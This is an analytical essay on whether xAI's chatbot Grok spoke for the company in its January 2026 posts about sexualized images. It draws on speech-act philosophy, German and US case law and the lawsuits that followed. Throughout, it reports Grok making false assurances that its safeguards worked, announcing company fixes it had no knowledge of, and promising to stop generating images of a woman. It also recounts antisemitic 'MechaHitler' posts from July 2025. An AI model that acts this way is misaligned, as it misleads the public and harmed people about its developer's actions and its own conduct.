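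In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds or text. The author chooses the sentiments and words. The principal is the one whose position the words express and who is committed to them. In conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator, and a politician may be the principal of a speech someone else wrote.

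Grok's automatic replies in January all had the same animator, the software that posts the model's text to X. By Goffman's definition, the user and the model share authorship of the apology post, because the user chose the sentiment by asking for heartfelt regret and the model chose the words. The same is true of the defiant post. The user who complained on January 2 chose neither the sentiment nor the words of the safeguards post, so the model was very probably its sole author.

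*ChatGPT og afsenderroller* (Larsen, 2024), a Danish article, describes the author as responsible for the content. Goffman's narrower definition, in which the author is whoever composes the words, works better for Grok, because someone other than the writer may have to answer for the words, as when a speaker employs a speechwriter.

A speaker can also present someone else as the principal without asking them. Gill's encyclopedia entry *Footing* (2023) describes a patient who wanted to raise the possibility of an AIDS test. She told her doctor that her children had always worried about her blood transfusions, and she voiced their question for them. This made the concern the children's, at least during the conversation. Grok similarly presented xAI as the principal of the safeguards post by writing "we". That wording made the post sound as if it spoke for xAI, but it doesn't establish whether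 xAI was committed to anything.

### How someone becomes a spokesperson

In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, and Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied it. In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig asks why this counts as a denial by Obama, who could have been asleep when Lewis spoke. He answers that a spokesperson's role, like money, works only because people accept it. Lewis's words committed Obama because Obama had authorized him and the public understood the arrangement.

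Ludwig therefore requires that the principal authorize the spokesperson, and that the audience understand the practice and know whom the principal has chosen. If both conditions are met, the audience may rely on the statement as if the principal had made it in person, and may hold the principal responsible if it is insincere.

In *Group Assertion*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2017) agrees that a spokesperson needs authority but denies that the audience must accept the spokesperson's role. She imagines a police chief in a sexist town who appoints a woman, Jane, to speak for the department. The townspeople refuse to accept Jane's role and ignore her. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the police, because the chief had the power to appoint her. Ludwig replies that the townspeople are only a small part of the relevant community, because many more people sustain the legal system that gives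 the chief his power.

Grok's situation was the reverse of Jane's. Many readers and reporters treated the chatbot as a spokesperson, but the company had not appointed it as one. The audience's belief is not enough by itself under either theory.

Under Lackey's full definition, a group asserts something through a spokesperson if the spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it, has authority to speak for the group on that range of subjects, and is using that authority at the time. In one of her examples, a spokesman for the tobacco company Philip Morris confides to his wife on vacation that the company ignored evidence about smoking, but he is speaking as a husband. In another, a spokesman with authority to discuss only the safety of smoking cannot name a favorite film on the company's behalf.

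The condition about intention is a problem for any chatbot. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue that ChatGPT has no beliefs or intentions and cannot assert or promise anything. If their argument also applies to Grok, then Grok could not be xAI's spokesperson in Lackey's sense, even if xAI formally appointed it.

Lackey discusses a related case in a footnote. Three committee members each submit information to an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion that none of them knew. She denies that the committee has asserted this conclusion, because no one intended to convey it. She supports this by pointing out that the members themselves could learn something from the report. An xAI engineer who read the safeguards post on January 2 might likewise have learned from it that the company had "identified lapses".

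A company can still speak through a machine without making it a spokesperson. Ludwig distinguishes a spokesperson from a written message or tape recording, which delivers the principal's own words. Grok's subscription notice of January 9 reflected a company decision, so it was closer to a recording than to a spokesperson's statement.

Other philosophers dispute parts of this theory. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the usual division of group statements into those that members make together and those that spokespersons make for the group. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's theory cannot separate what a group states from what it merely implies. That difference matters for the safeguards post, where "As noted" implies an earlier announcement without stating that there was one. Neither criticism gives a reason to think a social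 media account can commit a company without some form of authority.

### Had xAI given Grok authority?

xAI certainly allowed Grok to answer people without review. But permission to answer questions does not include permission to announce the company's findings. A bank that hires a cashier to deal with customers has not authorized the cashier to comment on the bank's solvency.

Lackey's theory offers another way Grok could have become a spokesperson. She describes protesters outside a dean's office, one of whom, Mary, tells reporters what "we" object to. On the first day, Mary is giving only her own view of what the group thinks. If the protesters keep meeting and nobody objects to her remarks, she eventually acquires the authority to speak for them. Grok had been answering questions about X and xAI for months before January, so perhaps the company's tolerance had given it authority in the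 same way.

However, the company had objected at least once. When Grok gave reasons for its own suspension in August 2025, Musk replied publicly that Grok didn't know the reason. His remark concerned a single incident, but Grok made the same kind of claim in January when it described what was going on inside the company.

xAI had also tried to separate Grok's opinions from its own. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation, from July 2025, of a fault in Grok 4. When a user asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions and searched for the views of xAI or Musk in order to align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt under which answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

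According to Lackey, a spokesperson's main duty is to say what best reflects the group's view. xAI had instructed Grok to do nearly the opposite. The instruction was about opinions, so it doesn't strictly rule out Grok reporting company news, but it would be a strange instruction to give a press officer.

### How could the company's position have reached Grok?

The safeguards post could count as xAI's even if no one at the company approved its exact wording. Lackey imagines Philip Morris telling a spokesperson that, no matter what, the company's official view is that smoking is safe. A reporter asks about a disease nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson answers that smoking does not cause it. Philip Morris has now denied something no member of the company had thought about.

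Ludwig is more cautious about such improvised answers. He would attribute only the gist to the principal and the details to the spokesperson. Asked in 2015 how better job opportunities could defeat the Islamic State, the State Department's Marie Harf answered, "I think there's a few stages here." A reporter could fairly write that the Obama administration had a plan in stages, but not that the administration claimed Harf thought so.

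On this view, if xAI had told Grok that engineers were repairing the filters, the gist of the safeguards post would be xAI's, though the company could still disown a detail such as "urgently". But Harf and the imaginary tobacco spokesperson had both received a position to work from, and xAI is not known to have given Grok one about the images.

Another of xAI's prompt changes in July 2025 may have made it harder for company news to reach the model. Willison quotes an instruction for Grok 4 not to trust the web or X on questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, and to rely on its existing knowledge instead. xAI added the instruction after a search led Grok to a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It is unclear whether the @grok account had a similar instruction in January, but if it did, the model would have been less likely to find even a genuine announcement about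 its own conduct.

Giving Grok authority would also have made xAI responsible for its mistakes. Lackey distinguishes a rogue spokesperson, who speaks without authority or outside it, from a bad one, who has authority but misreports the group's view through carelessness or incompetence. The group can disown a rogue's statements but has to retract a bad spokesperson's. If xAI had authorized Grok to describe the state of its safeguards, Grok's false claims on January 2 that they were blocking such images would have been xAI's claims too. Anyone who treats the admission of lapses as official has to explain why the denials a few hours later were not.

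### The two kinds of "we"

Readers had some reason to expect official statements from the @grok account, because xAI had used it for that purpose in July 2025. Over the next six months, the account posted at least four messages that used a corporate "we". People probably wrote some of them and the chatbot wrote others.

| Date | Words on the account | Probable author | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
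| July 8, 2025, at night | "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok" | xAI staff | Automatic text answers seemed to have stopped that afternoon |
| Night of July 11 to 12, 2025 | "We deeply apologize for the horrific behavior" | xAI staff | Details of code and tests from inside the company |
| Soon afterward | "We fixed a bug" | The model | A bantering reply to a user |
| January 2, 2026 | "We've identified lapses in safeguards" | Very probably the model | A reply to a user, without details |

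The apology of July 12 is the clearest case of a company statement. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) credits it to the team behind Grok. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) credits it to the company, xAI, as do Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* and Gánem's *xAI Apologizes for Grok’s Fueling of Hate Speech* (2025).

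Reporters' attributions are weak evidence on their own, since many reporters also credited xAI with the safeguards post. The contents of the July apology are better evidence. xAI wrote that it had changed some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and that the change was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 p.m. on July 8. This matches NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which reports that the bot appeared to stop giving public text answers by that afternoon.

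xAI also explained what each of the three lines of instructions it blamed had done. One told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this had led the model to go along with earlier posts in a thread, however unsavory, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

The short message of July 8 is much harder to tell apart from Grok's reply in January. Its author wrote that "we" were "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts", then switched to the company's name: "xAI has taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The safeguards post also switches from "we" to "xAI" and lacks details. The similarity weakens any argument that the safeguards post must be automatic because it is vague, since xAI's staff could be vague too.

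The automatic replies of July complicate the comparison further. Engadget quotes one to a user who complained that xAI had lobotomized Grok. The model replied that "we fixed a bug" through which outdated code had made "me" unknowingly repeat extremist posts, using "we" for the company and "me" for the chatbot. This was a fair summary of xAI's explanation, which the model had probably found in the thread, in a search or in its prompt. A regular reader of the account could therefore have learned to take "we fixed" as a sign that xAI had announced a fix.

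In January, Grok used the same pronoun, but no known announcement backed it. The layout of X offers some help, since the July apology was its own thread and the safeguards post was a reply to another user. On January 2, Belanger sensibly checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X Safety and Musk for an official acknowledgment and found none. But Grok's feed had to be included because xAI sometimes made announcements there. A reader who saw only a one-sentence screenshot could not tell whether it came from a reply or a thread.

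Company statements also have consequences that Grok's replies rarely have. After Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, xAI promised extra checks so that nobody could change the prompts without review. That July, lawmakers cited the promise in a letter to xAI and asked which checks it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Ludwig thinks the purpose of a group's statement is to make this kind of commitment. On his account, a group speaks sincerely if its members are jointly committed to acting in line with what it said, whatever they privately believe. In his example, a chess club votes separately on whether a library is central, convenient and well equipped. The club can officially hold that the library is all three even if every member rejects one of the points. By this test, the safeguards post would have been xAI's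 sincere word if its staff had treated the promise of urgent fixes as binding. There is no sign that they did, and the first restrictions came six days later.

### Does silence count as approval?

xAI never publicly corrected the safeguards post, as far as is known, and this is the best argument for treating it as the company's. Ludwig suggests that silence often amounts to endorsement, even when a spokesperson has gone beyond their authority, provided that the principal clearly knows about the statement and has had a chance to disown it. Courts have their own rules for this, but the ordinary idea is familiar. An employer who hears a junior employee promise a customer a refund and says nothing can hardly complain when the customer expects the money.

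The company very probably knew about the sentence, which Reuters and many other outlets were quoting. By its own account, its staff were searching for Grok's rule-breaking images at the time, and people doing that work would have had trouble missing the sentence. The company could have corrected it with one post.

xAI's silence about an ordinary Grok reply is not good evidence of approval, because the chatbot writes too many replies for the company to check them all. The @grok account was posting roughly 600,000 automatic replies a day in August 2025. If a person needed one minute to check each reply, the job would take 10,000 hours a day, or about 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. But this volume is a poor excuse for leaving uncorrected the handful of replies that made international news.

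A more serious problem with the argument from silence is that xAI also left Grok's other claims uncorrected. It is not known to have disowned the defiant post, in which Grok wrote that the company was too busy "revolutionizing tech", or the replies denying that the images existed. If silence meant approval, xAI would have approved the apology, the defiant post and the denials within about two days. X Safety's statement of January 3 did not settle the matter, since it mentioned none of these posts.

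The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen held that a spokesperson's statement counts as a group's testimony only if the group does not object to it. Lackey rejects this condition because an objection might come years later, and a company could then escape responsibility by claiming that it had never spoken. By the same reasoning, xAI's silence on January 3 could not change who was speaking on January 2. Ludwig allows a principal to stand behind a statement afterward, but he adds that this does not change what happened.

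So xAI's silence is weak evidence that the safeguards post was its position, but readers can fairly complain that the company let the public believe it had acknowledged a fault and was urgently correcting it. That belief did xAI some good, and the company remained free to deny later that it had said any of this.

### What developers tell their models

A developer can settle in advance whether its chatbot may speak for it, and the system prompt is the obvious place to do so. Outsiders can check only some developers' system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) reports that xAI and Anthropic have released theirs, and finds no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading systems. Even published prompts can be incomplete; Anthropic's, for example, left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

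Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a page on a Chinese developer site, reproduces a version of the @grok prompt that includes the instruction xAI published in May 2025 to be extremely skeptical. xAI also told the model to be balanced and neutral, answer in the user's language, keep replies under 750 characters and say when it was unsure. None of the instructions is about speaking for xAI, apologizing in its name or describing its internal work. The rule about uncertainty should have covered a question about what xAI's engineers were doing, but Grok expressed no doubt in the safeguards post. xAI may have changed the prompt by then.

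An archive kept by elifuzz (2026) includes a Grok chat assistant prompt dated February 17, 2026, six weeks after the apology, with the instruction "do not promise things you are not capable of doing". A model that followed this rule should not have told Ashley St. Clair that it would stop producing images of her. By this version, xAI had narrowed the rule about its own beliefs to cover only personal opinions on contentious political topics. The prompt still had no rule about official statements.

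xAI did know how to write one. Another chat prompt in the archive, probably from 2025, deals with questions about the price of a Grok subscription. The model was to send users to xAI's website, and xAI added, "Do not make up any information on your own." A similar line about incidents and investigations would have dealt with most of the problem in January. The company had taken more care over its prices.

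Anthropic gave a fuller instruction in its system prompt for Claude Opus 5, part of which Willison quoted in August 2026. Anthropic had added a notice about export controls and a suspension, events too recent to be in the model's training data. Claude is to confirm the events if a user asks, refer people to a linked statement for anything further, and search for newer information if it can or suggest checking Anthropic's site if it can't. The notice also states that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice".

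With such a notice, a company can inform the model of its position without using the model to announce it. A user who doubts the chatbot can follow the link and read what the company wrote. The quoted passage does not address what Claude should do if asked to apologize on Anthropic's behalf.

### Separate accounts, labels and instructions

The simplest remedy would be for xAI's staff to stop posting as Grok. Announcements would come from the company's account, and everything under Grok's name would be automatic. Screenshots usually include the account name, so readers could tell the two apart even without seeing the thread. xAI would lose some reach, because people who saw Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were more likely to see an apology on the same account. But Grok could post a link to the announcement, which would recover much of that audience.

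If staff and model continue to share an account, each post needs a label. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, observe that chatbots have taken over work such as drafting, advising and explaining without clearly signaling it. On the @grok account, the label would have to be in the post itself, because a note on the profile page is lost when someone copies the text. It would also have to be specific. "Automatic reply, not a statement by xAI" is more useful than "AI-generated", which readers could take to mean that a press officer drafted a company announcement with a chatbot. People may still stop noticing a label that appears 600,000 times a day.

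A better-targeted measure is to instruct the model to decline requests for official statements. In reply to the complaint of January 2, Grok could have written that it was an automated system, that it had no information about what xAI was doing, and that the user could report the images to the CyberTipline. It did link to the CyberTipline, which was the most useful part of its answer. Users who wanted an apology for fun could still get one, labeled in the first line as written at their request.

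Instructions of this kind sometimes fail, and a persistent user can often get a model to ignore them. xAI already used key words to screen requests for images, and it could back up the instructions with a similar filter that held back any reply in which Grok wrote "we" about xAI's investigations or repairs. The filter would catch some harmless posts, but at worst a user would wait a little longer for an answer.

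## Is a company legally answerable for what its chatbot says?

Courts can hold a company responsible for a chatbot's words even if nobody there wrote or authorized them. Much depends on what the person suing wants. Someone falsely accused by a chatbot wants the accusation stopped, or money for the damage. A customer to whom a chatbot promised a discount wants the discount. A victim of Grok's images might want to show a jury the words "lapses in safeguards" as an admission, which in law means a statement made by or for a party that can be used as evidence against it. Different rules govern liability for harm, binding promises and admissions, so a company can lose under one set and win under another.

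### Campact's case against xAI

A German court has already ruled against xAI over a post on the @grok account. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied to a user with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding, and it named a television news program and parliamentary reports as sources. The list included Campact, an organization that runs political campaigns. Grok wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government, but private donors finance Campact, according to Heise's *LG Hamburg*.

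On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court forbade xAI to make or spread the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court acted without a hearing, partly because the post was still online. If xAI breaks the order, it risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of up to six months for those responsible. The order itself imposes no fine, and the court valued the whole dispute at €10,000.

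Campact denied receiving state money directly or indirectly. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had the chance to do so but submitted nothing. The court therefore treated the claim as false without examining Campact's accounts.

The court dealt only briefly with the fact that an AI had written the post. It saw no reason to think that X users disregard Grok's factual claims because a machine wrote them. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so the court reasoned that users would, if anything, give them special weight. xAI was responsible for the text because it operated the account, and it had in any case made the statement its own by presenting it there. *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the court could apply the traditional standards of German media law because the statement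 had been published.

The order was provisional. When Heise reported on it, the main proceedings were pending and xAI could still challenge the injunction. No later judgment in the case is known.

Heise also asked Grok about Campact, and Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund it. When asked about the order, Grok wrote, "As xAI's AI, I respect applicable law and adjust my responses accordingly". As in the safeguards post, Grok was reporting a correction on the company's side. xAI may have changed something after the order, or Grok may have found news of the case in a search.

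### Google's AI overviews

A Munich court gave a much fuller explanation in LG München I (2026), decided on May 28. Two publishing companies had sued Google over its AI overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. In January, a search for one company's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's own autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "yes". The overview listed typical tricks, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and included advice on what to do about them. It also linked the publishers to another business, although none of the web pages it cited made that connection.

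Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed because the overview reworded and reordered the material and included claims that appeared on none of the cited pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked, so the overview was Google's own statement.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled that a search engine does not have to check every page it lists. It reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that the companies running them usually have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to Google's overviews. People can search without them, and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. If Google were not liable, the publishers might have no one to sue, because the websites it cited had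 never made the claims.

Google also said that users know they must check what an AI writes. The court replied that a statement doesn't become lawful just because readers could find out that it is false. It added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check all the links anyway.

The Munich reasoning, which could treat the text as the company's from the start, fits Grok better than the Hamburg court's phrase about xAI making the statement "its own". German courts normally use the Hamburg phrase when a website operator visibly takes responsibility for someone else's content, such as a guest author's, but Grok's claim about Campact had no other author.

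Both decisions come from lower courts in urgent proceedings, and higher courts may rule differently. The Munich court also left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains. The publishers had complained on February 2, first by email and then, after Google said it could not handle complaints at that address, through an online form.

Grok's January 2026 posts would count as xAI's statements under either court's reasoning, but that alone would not give anyone a legal claim. Campact could sue because Grok had said something false about Campact, whereas the apology and the safeguards post are mostly about Grok and xAI.

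American courts may be slower to hold a developer liable for its chatbot's false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon found that the claim was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that the text had harmed him.

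The German courts did not have to consider negligence, because a claimant in Germany can have a false statement stopped without proving fault, though damages usually require intent or negligence. This explains part of the difference, and the rest comes from the courts' assumptions about readers. The Hamburg court thought Grok's claims about its own reliability made people trust it, while the Georgia judge thought OpenAI's warnings should have made the journalist doubtful.

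### Can a chatbot make a promise for a company?

The best-known case about a chatbot's assurance to a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he went to Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date of his ticket, even if he had already traveled. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction afterward, but Air Canada refused.

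Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada referred to the terms of its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy.

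The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. It did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a promise, though news stories often describe the case that way. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. This was close to what he would have received if the promise had been binding, but he had to prove that he relied on the answer. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

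A machine can bind a company to a contract. Online shops routinely accept orders with no employee involved, and nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law that recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents", even when no person knew of the deal. But unlike a shop's software, which accepts orders on terms the shop has chosen, a chatbot can make up new terms.

The customer may also have chosen the chatbot's words. In December 2023, a man instructed a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said and to call each answer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. He did not get the car, and a court would have had good reason to refuse him, because he knew the dealer had not decided to sell it at that price. Grok also wrote its apology on instruction, from a user who had asked for a heartfelt note. That user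 could hardly claim to have relied on it as a promise from xAI.

The safeguards post is a little stronger as a promise because the user had not dictated it. But "urgently fixing" sets no date or standard, and the user gave nothing in return. Someone who left family photographs on X because of the post, and then found that Grok had altered them, could try an argument like Moffatt's. They would have to show that they had read the post and relied on it, and that their reliance was reasonable when Grok was giving other people different answers.

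Grok's promise to Ashley St. Clair that it would stop producing images of her was far more specific and concerned the product's own behavior. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if the other person reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. St. Clair could start to build such a claim if Grok's answer had led her to put off reporting the images or going to court. Jane Doe, the South Carolina woman who sued xAI in January 2026, could not, because she kept reporting the picture of her after Grok told her it had not made it. According to Berger Montague, she reported it to X several times a day until X removed it on the third day.

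### Why liability is not evidence of knowledge

The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for Grok's post because xAI operates the account. That reason would apply even if nobody at the company had ever heard of Campact. The post would not help prove that xAI's managers believed Campact lived on public money. Similarly, a railway may have to pay for an accident caused by a faulty green signal, but the signal is not evidence that anyone at the railway thought the line was clear.

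The difference matters to people suing over the images, because some of their claims are easier to win, or worth more, if they can prove that xAI knew its safeguards were failing and left the tool running. A message saying so from an xAI safety engineer on January 2 would be strong evidence. The safeguards post is worded like such a message, but its probable author had no known access to what the engineers were doing.

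Such an admission would be especially useful to plaintiffs in an American negligence case. Under the federal rules, they generally cannot use later repairs, such as xAI's restrictions of January 8, to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective, since companies might otherwise put off making repairs.

### The American rules on admissions

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own statements when the other side uses them, since the party has little basis to object that it could not cross-examine itself. The exemption also covers some statements by other people. The table compares the safeguards post with the requirements of each part of the exemption that could apply.

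| Kind of statement | What the rule requires | Difficulty with the safeguards post |
|---|---|---|
| The party's own | The party made the statement | No one at xAI is known to have written it |
| Adopted | The party showed that it accepted the statement or believed it | xAI neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Authorized | The party authorized "a person" to speak on the subject | Grok is not a person, and no such authorization is known |
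| By an agent or employee | The subject fell within the speaker's work for the party | American agency law treats a program as a tool, not an agent |

Under the rule, a statement also cannot by itself prove the speaker's authority or position. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence beyond Grok's "we" that xAI had let Grok speak for it on this subject.

An employee's remark is much easier to use. xAI's Parsa Tajik had no known authority to make announcements, so in ordinary usage his January 1 reply about tightening the guardrails would not count as xAI speaking. Under the rule, it would count as xAI's own words if the guardrails were part of his job.

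The rule fits a chatbot badly because it defines a statement as something a person intentionally asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally reentering the United States said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack marking the coordinates of the arrest. A federal appeals court ruled that the tack was not hearsay, because a program had placed it and no person had asserted anything. The same court covers California, where Doe filed her suit.

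On that reasoning, an automatic post by Grok is not hearsay either, and a plaintiff would not need the exemption for admissions. But someone who offers a machine's output as proof of a fact must normally also show that the machine produces accurate results. Google could explain how its program turns coordinates into a point on a map. Grok's contradictory replies about the safeguards would make its accuracy much harder to show.

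Whether a court treats Grok as an agent or a machine could decide whether its safeguards post is admissible against xAI, because a human agent's statement can be used against his employer even if he has no firsthand knowledge of what he describes. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee of a wolf sanctuary left its president a note saying that a wolf had bitten a child, though he had not seen it happen. An appeals court ruled that the jury should have seen the note and that it was admissible against both the employee and the sanctuary. If a judge treated Grok like that employee, its lack of firsthand knowledge of xAI's affairs would not keep the post out, and the jury would have to decide how much weight to give it.

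There is a case for treating the apology as xAI's own statement, because the hearsay exemption for an opposing party's statements rests more on fairness between opponents than on reliability. xAI built Grok, put it on a public account and has the records that would show how the post came about, so it is better placed than anyone to explain to a jury why its chatbot was wrong. A developer should not be able to take credit for an apparently frank reply and then keep that reply out of court. But this is an argument for holding xAI responsible for misleading people. It does not make the post evidence of what the engineers had found, since the program was only generating a likely continuation of a complaint.

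Plaintiffs could also argue that xAI adopted the post by leaving it uncorrected. American courts sometimes treat silence as agreement when a party knew of a statement and would naturally have denied it if it were untrue. xAI very probably knew of this one, though companies facing investigations often say nothing on their lawyers' advice. A judge could reasonably decide either way, but this seems to be the most promising argument for treating the post as an admission.

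### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft of Rule 707, a separate rule for machine output, for public comment. The comment period ended in February 2026. The draft applies when a party offers machine output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. The output would have to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

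The rule is not in force. Several judicial bodies and then the Supreme Court must approve a new federal rule of evidence, after which Congress has time to object. With comments closing in February 2026, this rule would normally take effect no earlier than December 1, 2027.

The draft would do little to settle the status of Grok's posts, because it does not address whether a company's chatbot speaks for the company. The drafters were thinking of cases such as a program that analyzes a fire and names its cause. One could read the safeguards post as a technical finding that the filters had failed, but it would then almost certainly fail the draft's test, since it gives no facts or method.

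### The lawsuits over Grok's images

In the Doe complaint, filed on January 23, 2026, Berger Montague did not treat Grok's apology as xAI's. The firm wrote that the company's response "was not to admit that it had made a mistake", three weeks after many news outlets had reported an admission. The complaint mentions Grok's apology to Doe herself, but only as something the chatbot wrote while denying that it had made the picture. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, warns that such replies are typically unreliable.

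The same complaint accuses xAI of defamation, alleging that it published false images of Doe and others through Grok. The complaint therefore treats xAI as responsible for what Grok posted, without claiming that Grok's words showed what xAI knew. Its main claims, for defective design and negligence, do not depend on those words.

The City of Baltimore took the opposite approach in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a complaint filed on March 24 under the city's consumer protection law. Its lawyers wrote that "through tweets posted on Grok's public account, Defendants admitted" to lapses in safeguards, and then quoted the "isolated cases" reply. They began the next paragraph with "Despite that admission" and accused the companies of leaving the tool in place. The city uses Grok's words to suggest that the companies knew about the problem and carried on.

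The city cited a CBS News article for the lapses. It also quoted Grok's "isolated cases" reply in full, which weakens the city's argument. The reply ends with "(214 chars)", apparently a count of its characters. A press officer would be unlikely to publish such a note, but a model working under a length limit might well leave one in. The count is also wrong, since the text before it runs to about 260 characters. This is some of the best evidence that the model wrote that reply, though it does not prove who wrote the safeguards post a day later.

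Baltimore might have made a stronger case with Grok's denials. Under the Maryland law that the complaint quotes, a misleading statement to consumers can be unlawful "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled". On January 2, Grok falsely told a user that its safeguards blocked sexualized images of children. If a court accepted that the companies were responsible for Grok's words, as the Hamburg court did, that reply could itself violate the law. The city would not have to prove what anyone at xAI believed when the model wrote it.

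Who is responsible for Grok's output also matters because Section 230, an American law, protects websites from many claims over content that comes from other people. Baltimore's lawyers seem to have had this defense in mind when they wrote that Grok created the images itself "rather than merely transmitting third-party material". The companies say that users are primarily responsible for what they generate, which would support the defense.

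Three teenagers from Tennessee brought another class action against xAI in March (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). A man had allegedly used an app running on xAI's technology to turn their photographs into abuse material, which he traded online. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing them, bases the case on how xAI designed, marketed and licensed its image generator. The firm's announcement of the suit does not mention Grok's apology or the safeguards post.

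Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia filed in a state court in Richmond and is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation. Oregon filed in Multnomah County and, Silverman reports, accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and failing to disclose known risks. Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones says in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that the company's "false reassurances" misled Virginians.

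Grok's denials of January 2 were also false reassurances, but the misleading statements that Rankin describes in the Virginia complaint came from X itself and concerned its new limits on editing pictures of real people. Neither Rankin nor Barmann mentions the apology or the safeguards post in reporting on the two suits. X's announcement is safer for a prosecutor to rely on because the company cannot say that a chatbot made it up.

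Several of these plaintiffs also rely on Grok's system prompt. According to Rankin, Virginia quotes instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. Lieff Cabraser cites the same instructions. People at xAI wrote the instructions, or at least chose to use them, so the instructions are far better evidence of what the company had considered than Grok's replies to users. The Doe complaint also quotes an xAI employee who posted in July 2025, shortly before the launch of Grok Imagine, that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. When someone expressed surprise that xAI did safety work, he answered, "working on it".

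No court is known to have ruled on whether Grok's January posts count as admissions by xAI. If Baltimore's case gets far enough, the companies' lawyers will normally have to sign a document admitting or denying the city's claim that the companies "admitted" the lapses. Plaintiffs in the federal cases can also require xAI to choose someone to testify under oath on its behalf. They could ask who wrote the safeguards post, and xAI would have to answer from its records.

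## Does it matter that headlines said Grok apologized?

Unlike a court, the reporters who covered Grok's posts on January 2 could not order xAI to explain who wrote them. They were working to a deadline, with the text of the posts and an automatic email from the company. Their wording largely determined whether readers thought that a company had admitted a fault or that a chatbot had replied to strangers on X.

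### How news outlets worded the story

Newsweek, The Hill and The Daily Beast reported in their articles that a user had asked for the apology, but their headlines didn't indicate this. CBS News left out the request and wrote that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility" for the images. "Independently" is wrong, because a user had requested the apology and specified its tone. In their first story for Reuters, Mishra and Sriram mentioned only the safeguards post and some of Grok's other replies, not the apology.

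Most of these outlets credited the safeguards post to Grok, including Reuters, CNBC, CBS News, the Guardian and The Hill. Engadget's article, *Elon Musk's Grok AI posted CSAM image following safeguard 'lapses'*, called the post "a response from Grok". CBS News and The Hill also made clear that Grok was answering another user. Forbes and KnowTechie credited the company instead.

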